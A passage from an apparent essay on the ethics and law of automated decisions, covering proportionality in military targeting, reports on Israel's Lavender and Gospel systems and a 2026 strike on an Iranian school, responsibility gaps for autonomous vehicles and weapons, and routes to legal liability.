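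Distinguishing military targets from civilians is mostly a question of fact, though people also dispute the categories. Savage reports in *To Protect Civilians, Pentagon Tightens Rules on Combat* that the Pentagon revised its manual's rules on when troops may fire at a military target with human shields or weapons-factory workers nearby.

Proportionality is harder to apply because it requires weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. Written as a formula, it permits an attack if C ≤ k × A, where C is the expected number of civilian deaths, A is the military advantage, and k is the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. The law doesn't specify a unit for A or a value for k.

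The number of civilians that a military allows a strike to endanger can change greatly while the law stays the same, as Israel's recent practice shows. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reports a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Israeli protocols had four risk levels, which allowed a strike to endanger no civilians, up to five, up to 10 or up to 20. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached 10. On 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas-led attackers had killed up to 1,200 people in Israel and seized about 250 hostages, an order made 20 the standard limit. In November, the military halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

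The military acknowledged the change and told the Times that the conflict was unprecedented, citing the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. This partly justifies the change, because stopping a fighter can be worth more when a country fears invasion, and the legal test compares civilian harm with military advantage. But the order applied the same limit to a wide range of targets, including lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds, and those targets' military value can't all have risen to the same level.

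An auditor should also ask whether the officers applied the limit of "up to 20" to expected deaths or to possible deaths. A strike with a one-in-ten chance of killing 100 civilians has an expected toll of 10, so it passes only if the limit applies to expected deaths.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with US Army funding, described a way to build these limits into a machine. Their "ethical governor" is software that sits between an armed robot's planner and its weapons and can block an attack. It works in four steps:

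1. Check that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. People set the required level before the mission.
2. Block the attack if it breaks a prohibition, such as the one on damaging hospitals.
3. Block it if no order requires it, so that the robot holds fire by default.
4. Search for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with an acceptable level of damage to civilians and their surroundings.

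The last step needs a value for k, and the prototype took it from a table.

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The designers called these values purely hypothetical and tested the governor only in simulation. In one test, it blocked a drone attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy rated 2 for necessity stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. The designers, rather than the law, classed those deaths as "low" damage when they filled in the table.

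The search also has a less visible bias toward the most effective weapon, because it starts with that weapon and stops at the first one with an acceptable release point. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb destroys a small convoy 90 percent of the time and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, while a missile succeeds 20 percent of the time and endangers them within 20 feet. The drone carried four missiles, which together would succeed about 59 percent of the time if the shots were independent. If the bomb's damage is within the limit, the governor never compares it with the missiles. A commander might still prefer the bomb, but the duty to take precautions suggests that somebody should make that comparison.

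A lawyer could object to the whole approach because the law leaves proportionality to a commander's judgment of each attack in its circumstances, and a table replaces that judgment with a lookup. The lawyer would be right that no table can be correct for every case. But Israel's four levels were also a table, which people applied. If a limit is written down, outsiders can at least ask who chose it, which they can't do if it exists only in a commander's head. The governor is easiest to defend as an extra veto, because it can then stop an attack that a person has approved but can't start one. Even then, it depends on accurate facts about the target, and its designers named the accuracy of those facts as a major assumption.

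### The reports about Israel's targeting software

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is the best-known account of targeting software in use. It was published in April 2024 by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, and relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such tools during the war. They described a program, Lavender, that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Another tool signalled when a marked man had entered his family's home. According to Common Dreams, +972 also reported that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and more than 100 for a senior one.

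In a reply to the Guardian, the Israeli military (IDF) denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. That is hard to reconcile with the military's earlier claim, reported in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), that another system, the Gospel, rapidly identified enemy combatants and equipment while reducing civilian casualties. The IDF may be distinguishing between locating known fighters and deciding who is a fighter.

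| Question | Officers' accounts | The military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A program that marks people for attack | A database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of approved targets |
| Who checks the names? | Some units checked carefully, while others accepted the listing | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| How many civilians may a strike endanger? | Up to 20, under a standing order | Commanders assess each target individually |

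The accounts overlap more than they seem to. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the software to a specialised search engine and argues that the important question is what vetting follows its initial output. The later Times investigation suggests that the vetting varied by unit. Some officers would confirm that a man was a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that other units treated a listing in Lavender as enough. The military denied that this was policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did it.

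The civilian allowance is better established than the role of AI. Reporters verified the orders with officers who knew their content, and the military accepts that its rules changed. The 20-second figure comes from one officer, and nobody has published how the army measured the 10 percent error rate or how many strikes relied on a listing alone. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the military's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which risked breaking the rules on distinction and precautions.

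In September 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims* described a film in which anonymous officers allege that the military built civilian deaths into its targeting decisions. The military rejected the film's claim about AI-assisted targeting, according to The Times of Israel's *Daily Briefing Sept. 14* (2026).

### A fixed allowance and thousands of targets

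The rule limited civilian deaths per strike but not in total. If officers had attacked all 37,000 people on the reported list and used the full allowance of 20 civilian deaths each time, the rule would have permitted 740,000 civilian deaths, about a third of Gaza's population. The allowance was a maximum, not an estimate, and actual deaths were far lower.

On 8 October 2023, the military limited the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger to 500 a day, enough for 25 strikes at the full allowance. It removed the limit two days later. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read even that limit as a quota.

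In earlier wars, the work of finding targets had in practice limited how many the Israeli air force could strike. Officers had typically used a "target bank" of a few hundred researched names and places, and in 2023 the air force used up much of it within days. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells a newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014 and about three times the daily rate.

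Software that removes this shortage of targets changes the effect of the allowance, because the extra targets tend to be less important. In this invented example, "points" measure military advantage, and the average strike kills two civilians, a tenth of what the rule permits.

| Targets | Number | Advantage of each | Civilian deaths | Deaths per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior commanders | 100 | 20 points | 200 | 0.1 |
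| Mid-ranking fighters | 1,000 | 5 points | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| Low-ranking fighters | 10,000 | 1 point | 20,000 | 2 |

The average strike on each group is well within the limit, but the third group accounts for 90 percent of the deaths and 59 percent of the advantage. A limit of one expected death per point of advantage would permit the average strike on the first two groups and forbid it on the third. A fixed allowance is therefore poorly suited to a list that reaches far down the ranks, even if an allowance of 20 was defensible for the people at the top.

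Ben Daniel, who calls the campaign a genocide, argues that judging attacks one at a time, as the law does, reveals almost nothing about the overall result when an army produces targets by the thousand. A defender of the strikes could reply that an enemy with tens of thousands of fighters presents tens of thousands of lawful targets, and that a high total doesn't prove that any one attack was excessive. That is correct under the law as the IDF describes it, but it doesn't help a validator, who has to judge the rule's effects across all the cases it covers, as with a car's threshold for swerving. Commanders, not software, chose the allowance for each target, but whoever introduces a faster way to find targets should have to reconsider that allowance.

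The estimates that officers compared with the allowance were also weak. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone signals to estimate how many residents had left each one, and typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. Suppose 20 people lived in a building before the war and three-quarters of the sector's residents have left. The model predicts that five people remain in the building. If relatives from elsewhere have gathered there, the true number could be 25, and the strike would exceed an allowance of 20. The model could be right on average across a sector and still undercount people in crowded buildings, where an error could kill the most people.

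Relaxing precautions can lead to more deaths, as two attacks on the same man show. Before striking the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, in 2014, the military phoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile, and nobody died. In October 2023, after an order had made warning shots optional, a one-ton bomb killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. The 2014 warnings had a military drawback, because they also let al-Najjar escape. Under the principle of proportionality, an officer must judge whether killing him justified those 20 deaths, and the law gives no figure to check that judgment against.

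### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. They did so with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir's software.

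The Pentagon began investigating the strike on a school in Iran in March but had not published its findings by late November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that an intelligence review started late. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the results in July.

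The public knows about the causes through officials who spoke to reporters. O'Connor summarises press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. A Bloomberg investigation also blamed old satellite images and staffing cuts, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). That headline overstates the findings, in which AI was one of several contributing causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

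None of this shows that the moral rule was faulty. Every version of the principle of distinction forbids an attack on a school full of children, and no plausible value of k would permit one. If the target file described the building as military, officers could have misapplied a sound rule by relying on false information. Arkin's governor would have failed in the same way, because its prohibition on attacking a school works only if its data identify the building as a school.

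An army has to decide how old its information may be before someone must check it again, and that rule could still have mattered in Minab. A longer limit allows faster strikes but endangers anyone who has moved in since the last check. If one record in 200 were out of date, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about five outdated entries. Journalists have not reported what limit applied there, or whether there was one.

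The strike also can't show that AI makes such errors more common. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, working without AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing practice can lead to the same error faster.

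### What human approval can check

Most proposals for limiting these dangers call for human control but differ on how much. A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but set no minimum. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy. In March, the admiral in charge of the war said AI tools were helping leaders make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react.

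Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict where and how long others may operate. Governments have discussed a treaty for years at UN meetings in Geneva, and the UN Secretary-General set a 2026 target for concluding one. In November 2026, Iran's ambassador told the UN Security Council that rapid technological advances were raising the risk of miscalculation and civilian casualties.

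Much of this debate concerns weapons that attack without further approval. Lavender and Maven reportedly leave approval to a person, so an army using them could meet a demand for human approval and still allow only 20 seconds for each decision. Human approval means someone can be questioned afterwards, which matters to the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody would be responsible for killings by a fully autonomous weapon. But that person may have given approval without checking anything.

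Suppose software marks 1,000 people as targets and 100 of them are not militants. If ten of those 100 are women, a reviewer who checks only that each target is male removes ten errors and approves the other 90. The error rate falls from 10 percent to 9.1 percent.

A short final review can be reasonable if analysts have already spent hours on the file, as the IDF's directives seem to expect, so its length alone is a poor measure of scrutiny. It is more useful to know whether the reviewer has information that the software lacked. A second person who reads the same outdated record will make the same mistake, as cars with a shared fault do. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, but they also need the time and evidence to do so.

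The Israeli military lacked time to check its targets partly by choice. Tracing the phones of a building's other residents could take officers more than an hour. Spending an hour on each of 15,000 targets over 35 days would have required about 54 people working eight-hour shifts, and the military had hundreds of intelligence officers looking for targets. This estimate leaves out the shortage of Arabic speakers and the danger that a target would move during the check. Even so, commanders could have struck fewer targets and checked each one more carefully.

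An army could test its reviewers in an exercise by adding 100 files on known civilians to the ones they review and counting how many they reject. If they reject 95, their approval is good evidence that a target is genuine, but if they reject only ten, it is very weak evidence. Even excellent reviewers would only check that a strike complies with the rules. An officer who correctly applies an allowance of 20 civilian deaths has not examined whether the allowance should be 20.

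Judging a targeting rule requires evidence from after the strikes. Lewis thinks it matters more whether anyone checks the results than whether a human or a machine made the decision. Eleven officers told the Times that Israel's reviews rarely tried to count the civilians killed, which made it almost impossible to judge the casualty model. The IDF notes that the law assesses a commander's decision on what was known beforehand, not on the outcome. That is a fair standard for blaming a commander, but an army still needs the outcomes to correct its next estimates. If officers predicted 600 civilian deaths across 200 strikes and a count found 1,200, later estimates should double. A strike previously expected to kill 11 civilians would then be expected to kill 22, which exceeds a limit of 20.

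## Deciding who is morally responsible

An officer who relied on a careful estimate may deserve no blame when a strike kills more civilians than anyone expected, but the families of the dead will still want somebody to answer for it. People injured by an AV are in a similar position. They may want someone to blame, someone to explain and apologise, or someone to pay for their care, and these may be different people. Blaming someone means believing that they did wrong and deserve resentment or punishment, but a person can owe an explanation or compensation without having done wrong.

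### Control and knowledge

A person is to blame for a harm only if they helped to cause it. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, sets out two further conditions that most philosophers accept. The person must have had some control over whether the harm happened, and they must have known, or should have known, that it could happen.

In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate the difference between causing harm and being to blame for it with a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly got in her eye, she caused the deaths but is not to blame for them. She is to blame if she dropped the tube on purpose. Ignorance doesn't always excuse people from blame. A driver who causes a crash by running a red light is still to blame even if he didn't know the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it.

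### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some machines leave nobody who meets these conditions. His argument has four premises:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could neither control nor foresee.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has enough control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for harm it does while working as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it has a flaw.
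3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

If all four are true, machines will cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waits will become as short as possible, but could not have predicted this particular wait.

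Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He imagines one that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and he rules out each candidate for blame. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the weapon might choose wrong targets, or if it has learned to make choices they could not predict. The commander is not to blame, because he did not control the choice. The machine cannot be held responsible, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, since we owe our enemies at least that much respect. He concludes that armies should not deploy such weapons.

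These arguments are mainly about blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish a gap in blame from three others. The examples here are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame | A well-tested car makes an error that nobody could have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain and justify what the system did | Engineers cannot tell a cyclist why the car judged the gap safe |
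| Public accountability | Officials who can explain it to citizens | A city has approved a car without seeing its thresholds |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise and carry out their duty to prevent harm | A team tunes the brakes for comfort and nobody considers pedestrians |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If a company fired an engineer after every crash, the public would have someone to blame but still no explanation of the rule.

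*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and would split it into problems of knowledge ("epistemic responsibility gaps") and problems of control ("control misalignments"). Lauwaert and Oimann make a related point about the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized near Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ferry's design had faults. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out how much responsibility each of them had. Many AV crashes will be like this, so investigators should not conclude that nobody is to blame just because the blame is hard to divide.

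### Control over the risk

Matthias's premise about learning fits today's AVs poorly. The Waymo cars drove past school buses because of a software release that engineers could have tested further, not because of anything the cars learned on the road. A neural network can still surprise people who tested it well, so being able to test software before release reduces the responsibility gap but does not eliminate it.

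Lauwaert and Oimann also deny that blame requires control at the moment of harm. A driver with epilepsy who injures a cyclist during a seizure has no control of the wheel, but he is responsible for the injury if he knew he might have a seizure and drove anyway. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Himmelreich makes a similar argument about a commander, who cannot control what an autonomous weapon does but can control the risk by deciding whether to use it. A company that releases AVs knows they may hit cyclists, even if it can't predict which cyclist or when. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a responsibility gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

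The argument works better against companies than against passengers. Lauwaert and Oimann think the person using the car is the most obvious candidate for blame, because users should know what self-driving cars can do. But the driver with epilepsy makes the road more dangerous, while someone who chooses an AV that crashes less often than human drivers makes it safer. If knowing that a vehicle might hit someone were enough to make its user blameworthy, everyone who takes a taxi would be to blame for its crashes.

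Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces responsibility to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate a task to the machine, including those who designed, approved and used it. They are to blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of the risk assessment, or if the purpose did not justify the risk. In one of Porter's invented cases, a car avoids a traffic jam by taking a street beside a park, and its sensors are slow to detect a child in the striped shadows of the trees. Even if nobody could have foreseen the problem with the shadows, those who took part in the decision are to blame under Porter's test if a quicker trip to the supermarket did not justify the risk to people on that street.

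Sparrow could reply that taking a risk is different from choosing a victim. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer for them, so no one is responsible for the civilians they kill. Lauwaert and Oimann draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, because most people would hold the officer who armed the child responsible. Sparrow is right that the officer did not choose the victims, but the officer's decision to arm someone he could not control is the one that matters to anyone judging whether to release a system.

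### Whether a gap exists and whether it matters

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. According to Oimann and Tollon's summary, he argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that takes several forms, including demanding answers and assigning blame, so there is no single gap for a machine to create.

Oimann and Tollon think the two sides fail to address each other's arguments because they disagree about what makes someone responsible. One view is that people are responsible if they have certain capacities, such as control, and that our reactions at best reflect whether they have them. The other, from the philosopher Peter Strawson, is that our practices of resenting, blaming and thanking one another are what make people responsible. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who held Strawson's view and also believed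 there was a responsibility gap.

Suppose the public blamed a robotaxi passenger who was asleep when the car crashed. Someone who puts capacities first would call this a mistake. A follower of Strawson must add a requirement that blame fit its target, because otherwise popular opinion would decide who was guilty. With that requirement, both can agree that the passenger deserves no blame, so their dispute may matter less for cars than for philosophy.

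Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that responsibility gaps may arise but need not worry us much. People who were negligent, reckless or malicious are still to blame, so the gap covers only harm that nobody caused through carelessness or malice. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, as a calamity is. He adds that a truly autonomous robot would break the link between its makers and the harm it causes, so nobody could show that the makers had been careless. Since nobody has yet built such a robot, as Champagne himself says, Königs has the better argument about the cars now on the road.

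The argument from definition also assumes, without proof, that someone needs to be responsible. Without that need, the absence of a responsible person is not a gap. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, few people would think anyone should be, and society bears the cost.

Lauwaert and Oimann doubt that someone must always be held responsible for a death. Engineers can prevent a repeat by correcting the software, and a funeral can affirm the dead person's worth without identifying a culprit. They are right about prevention, at least when the engineers can find the fault. The funeral is a weaker example, because Sparrow argues that relatives are entitled to know why someone died and who was responsible, and they can't learn that from a ceremony.

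### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that harm from AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. By "responsible" he means answerable, which is having a duty to give reasons for one's conduct to the people it harmed. He holds that people have this duty if they helped to cause a harm and had an obligation to guard against it, even when they were not at fault.

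Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through pure bad luck. It would still be callous of him to say the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, even a short one. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that people who fail to do what they had reason to do still have reason to do the next best thing. For example, parents who can't take their children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

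Kiener then applies the test to a crash in fog. An engineer's software speeds up when it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with poor grip. The car skids and crashes, which neither factor would have caused alone. The engineer and the owner both owe an answer, and in a real case so would testers, regulators and many others. Kiener sees a dilemma, because it's impractical to question everyone and unjust to pick a few people arbitrarily.

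But picking a few people need not be arbitrary. Kiener accepts that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first. After an AV crash, that usually means starting with the people who chose the rule and hold the records.

People can also volunteer to take responsibility. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks whether people can take responsibility for harm simply by declaring that they do. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what a machine does. An AV company could name an executive to accept this responsibility, but the promise would mean little unless that executive could also stop the cars.

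Goetze also distinguishes taking responsibility from being to blame. If a child angrily pours hot gravy onto a cousin's lap, the parents should apologise and help to clean up, although they did nothing wrong. Goetze calls this connection "moral entanglement", which arises when people cannot clearly separate their own agency from somebody else's behaviour. Designers are entangled with a car because they chose its goals and training data. They should therefore apologise for harm it causes, explain what happened, help to make amends and change the system.

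This account explains what is wrong when a company says only that the software did it. But Goetze makes the duty stronger the more the connection matters to a person's identity. A devoted engineer would then owe more than a colleague who did the same work only for the salary, which seems unfair. Kiener's test avoids this problem because it depends on what people did and what they had a duty to prevent.

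### Blaming the nearest human

Responsibility can easily fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator has little real control but absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

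Uber's operator in Tempe was in this position, since the car alerted her too late to act. The idea of a crumple zone doesn't clear her, because she was inattentive, but it is a reason to ask whether some of the blame placed on her belongs to other people.

The remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus was not loading is a better candidate. Suppose, hypothetically, that each remote worker answers 480 questions in a shift and gets one in 1,000 wrong, which would be very good work. A staff of 70 would still make about 34 mistakes a day. A company that relies on these answers has in effect planned for those mistakes, so it should answer for them unless a worker was unusually careless. The same applies to an intelligence officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target.

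An investigator can check for a crumple zone by asking whether the person had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. If any of these was missing, the investigator should look at whoever designed the job.

### Sharing the burden among users

Passengers in an AV have even less chance to intervene. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2015) argue that it would be wrong to blame users for inattention if they never had a real chance to prevent a crash. But they think users can share the cost of crashes, because everyone who uses an AV exposes other people to some risk.

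If two people use identical cars in the same way and one car hits a cyclist, the users differ only in luck. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore reject making the unlucky user pay alone and propose that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance.

The proposal is a fair way to pay for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented, but using it to pay for a company's mistakes would give the company less reason to avoid them. The proposal also doesn't give the injured person an explanation, because no user knows why the car did what it did.

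### A car that follows a contested rule

In the cases so far, the system has done something its makers did not want, but an AV can also injure someone by following an approved rule. The AV in the earlier example cannot stop before it reaches a stalled car with three people in it. It is empty because its owner has sent it to collect a relative. After public hearings, an authority has approved and published a rule that an AV must take whichever path will injure fewer people. The AV swerves as the rule requires, sparing the three people but seriously injuring a bystander on the pavement. She would have been unhurt under a ban on redirecting harm, which many reasonable people defend.

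The responsibility-gap argument doesn't apply here, because the designers had control, could predict what the car would do, and knew that it would sometimes injure bystanders. The dispute is about whether they did anything wrong.

Matthias's rule for ordinary machines would make the owner responsible, because the car worked as specified. For example, he holds a candle's owner responsible for burning down the house while using the candle normally. But the owner of this AV had no say in whom it would hit, whereas a candle's owner decides where to light it.

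In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher suggests that a responsibility gap can sometimes be welcome, because machines could relieve people of choices in which every option sacrifices something morally important. An AV relieves its driver of such a choice, but not the people who wrote and approved its rule, because they made the same choice in advance.

### Whether a reasonable moral mistake excuses

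Suppose the rule is wrong and a car should never swerve into a bystander, but the designers believed otherwise after studying the arguments and listening to objections. Goetze describes two accounts of when such ignorance is itself blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman holds that it must result from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong, such as suppressing a critical report. George Sher holds that ignorance can be blameworthy if it comes from the person's character, such as a habit of not thinking about pedestrians. A careful and honest team would probably be excused on either account.

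But the team knew the question was contested. If its members were 60 percent confident in the rule, they accepted a 40 percent chance of wronging the bystander. Like the driver with epilepsy, they knowingly took a risk, though theirs was a risk of acting wrongly.

But that driver, unlike the team, could have stayed at home. By the team's own estimate, choosing the opposite rule would have carried a 60 percent chance of wronging the people in the stalled car. If the team had left the rule out, the ordinary cost function would have determined what the car did. A reasonable mistake therefore excuses the team if every available option carried a serious moral risk.

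The excuse fails if the team overlooked a better option, such as having the car drive slightly slower on that street so it could stop in time. The team would then be to blame for the speed, even if not for the decision to swerve.

Sincerity does not make a mistake reasonable. A designer might honestly believe that poor pedestrians matter less, but could not defend that belief against the objections raised in any fair hearing.

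### Imposing a rule on people who never agreed

The bystander may also object that she never accepted the rule, and perhaps voted against everyone who supported it. On this argument, it is wrong to use a disputed moral view to decide who gets hurt, even if the view is correct.

The opposite rule would also be an imposition, because the three people in the stalled car never agreed that an AV should hit them to spare a bystander. Keeping AVs off the road would leave everyone exposed to human drivers, whose habits nobody agreed to either. If every option imposes something contested, then imposing something contested can't be enough to make an act wrong.

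The bystander could answer that swerving uses force against someone who was safe, so the burden of proof should fall on those who want to swerve. That is a serious argument for the ban on redirecting harm, but it can't serve as a neutral test of which rules people may impose, because the people in the stalled car reject it.

She has a stronger complaint about how the authority chose and applied the rule. The authority would wrong her if it kept the rule secret, refused to listen to pedestrians, or chose a contested rule when a less contested one would have worked as well. It would also wrong her if it expected people like her to bear the burden of other people's safety without compensation. Public hearings address only some of these objections.

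### What public approval changes

The company might say that it only did what the authority approved. Sparrow offers some support for this defense, arguing that a manufacturer who discloses a weapon's limitations is no longer responsible for them, because whoever sends it into battle accepts the risk. An AV company that publishes its rule and test results similarly lets the authority make an informed decision.

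When an authority approves a rule, it takes on responsibility of its own, but the company remains responsible too and still has to justify carrying the rule out. Kiener quotes Zimmerman's remark that people do not cut up responsibility "like a pie". If two people cause a death together, neither is innocent just because the other also contributed.

Approval changes the justification the company has to give. Instead of explaining why its own moral opinion should decide who gets hurt, the company can reply that a body with the right to settle the dispute did so, and that the result was reasonable.

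Even a legitimate authority can permit something wrong. Goetze retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former soldier. In Afghanistan, a small girl scouting for the Taliban spotted Scharre's sniper team. Scharre says the law of war would have allowed them to shoot her, but nobody on the team suggested it, and he thinks it would have been immoral. Public approval is therefore a good reason to follow a rule that reasonable people dispute, but not to follow one that is plainly indefensible.

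Approval also covers only what the authority knew. If the company reported that the car would injure a bystander in one swerve out of 100, but its own tests showed five out of 100, the authority never approved the rule the car follows. The company would be to blame for the difference.

### What each party owes the bystander

If everyone was honest and careful and no better option was available, nobody in this case deserves blame. They still owe her something.

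| | To blame only if | Explanation owed | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | They hid doubts or overlooked a safer option | How they turned the rule into software, given through the company | None personally |
| Company | It misreported the risks or released the car carelessly | What the car did and why | Her immediate costs |
| Approving authority | It ignored evidence or the people at risk | Why it chose this rule over the alternatives | A share from public funds if the whole public benefits |
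| Owner | The owner misused or neglected the car | An acknowledgement that it was the owner's car | A contribution shared with other users |
| Public | Citizens knowingly supported an indefensible rule | Given through the authority | Through taxes, if public funds pay a share |

The bystander has a claim to compensation even if no one did wrong. The rule protected three people but harmed her, and those who benefit from such a rule should share her loss. If the authority had chosen the opposite rule, the three people in the stalled car would have had a similar claim.

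Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's proposal suits this purpose. In the city of one million described earlier, where half the residents travel by car, the rule injures 100 bystanders a year and greatly reduces the risk to car users. Paying each injured person $200,000 would cost $20 million a year, which is $40 for each car user or $20 for each resident. Charging only car users is fairer here, because people who only walk would otherwise pay towards a rule that makes them less safe. Money would not fully make up for a serious injury, so the fund would not justify a rule that was otherwise indefensible.

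An apology is harder to get right. Kiener's lorry driver can truthfully tell the parents that he did his best and failed. The company and the authority can't say that, because the car did what they intended. If they apologised for the rule and kept it, the bystander could reasonably doubt that the apology was sincere. They should tell her that they knew the rule would hurt some people in her position, explain why they chose it, and acknowledge how it harmed her. They should also apologise for anything they did badly, such as making her wait months for an answer.

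Someone who helped choose the rule should give her that answer in person. Otherwise a junior employee who had no say in the rule will probably have to do it and face the family's anger. Before the first car goes into service, the company and the authority could each assign this task to someone who helped choose the rule, and give them the power to reopen the decision if the bystander raises an objection that the hearings missed.

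## Deciding who is legally liable

The bystander injured by the AV can ask for an explanation and an apology, but she needs a legal claim to make anyone pay. Legal liability does not always match moral blame. A blameless car owner may have to pay for her treatment, while a careless design team pays nothing because nobody can prove its choice caused her injury.

### Five routes

| Route | What the claimant or the state must prove | Whom it usually reaches |
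|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm | Drivers, remote workers, fleet operators, developers |
| Product liability | A defect in the car or its software caused the harm | The manufacturer, sometimes an importer or seller |
| Strict liability of the keeper | The vehicle caused the harm while in operation | The person or company that runs the vehicle, and their insurer |
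| Criminal charge | A particular defendant committed an offence, beyond reasonable doubt | Usually an individual, sometimes a company |
| Regulatory penalty | A company broke a regulation or a permit condition | The manufacturer or permit holder |

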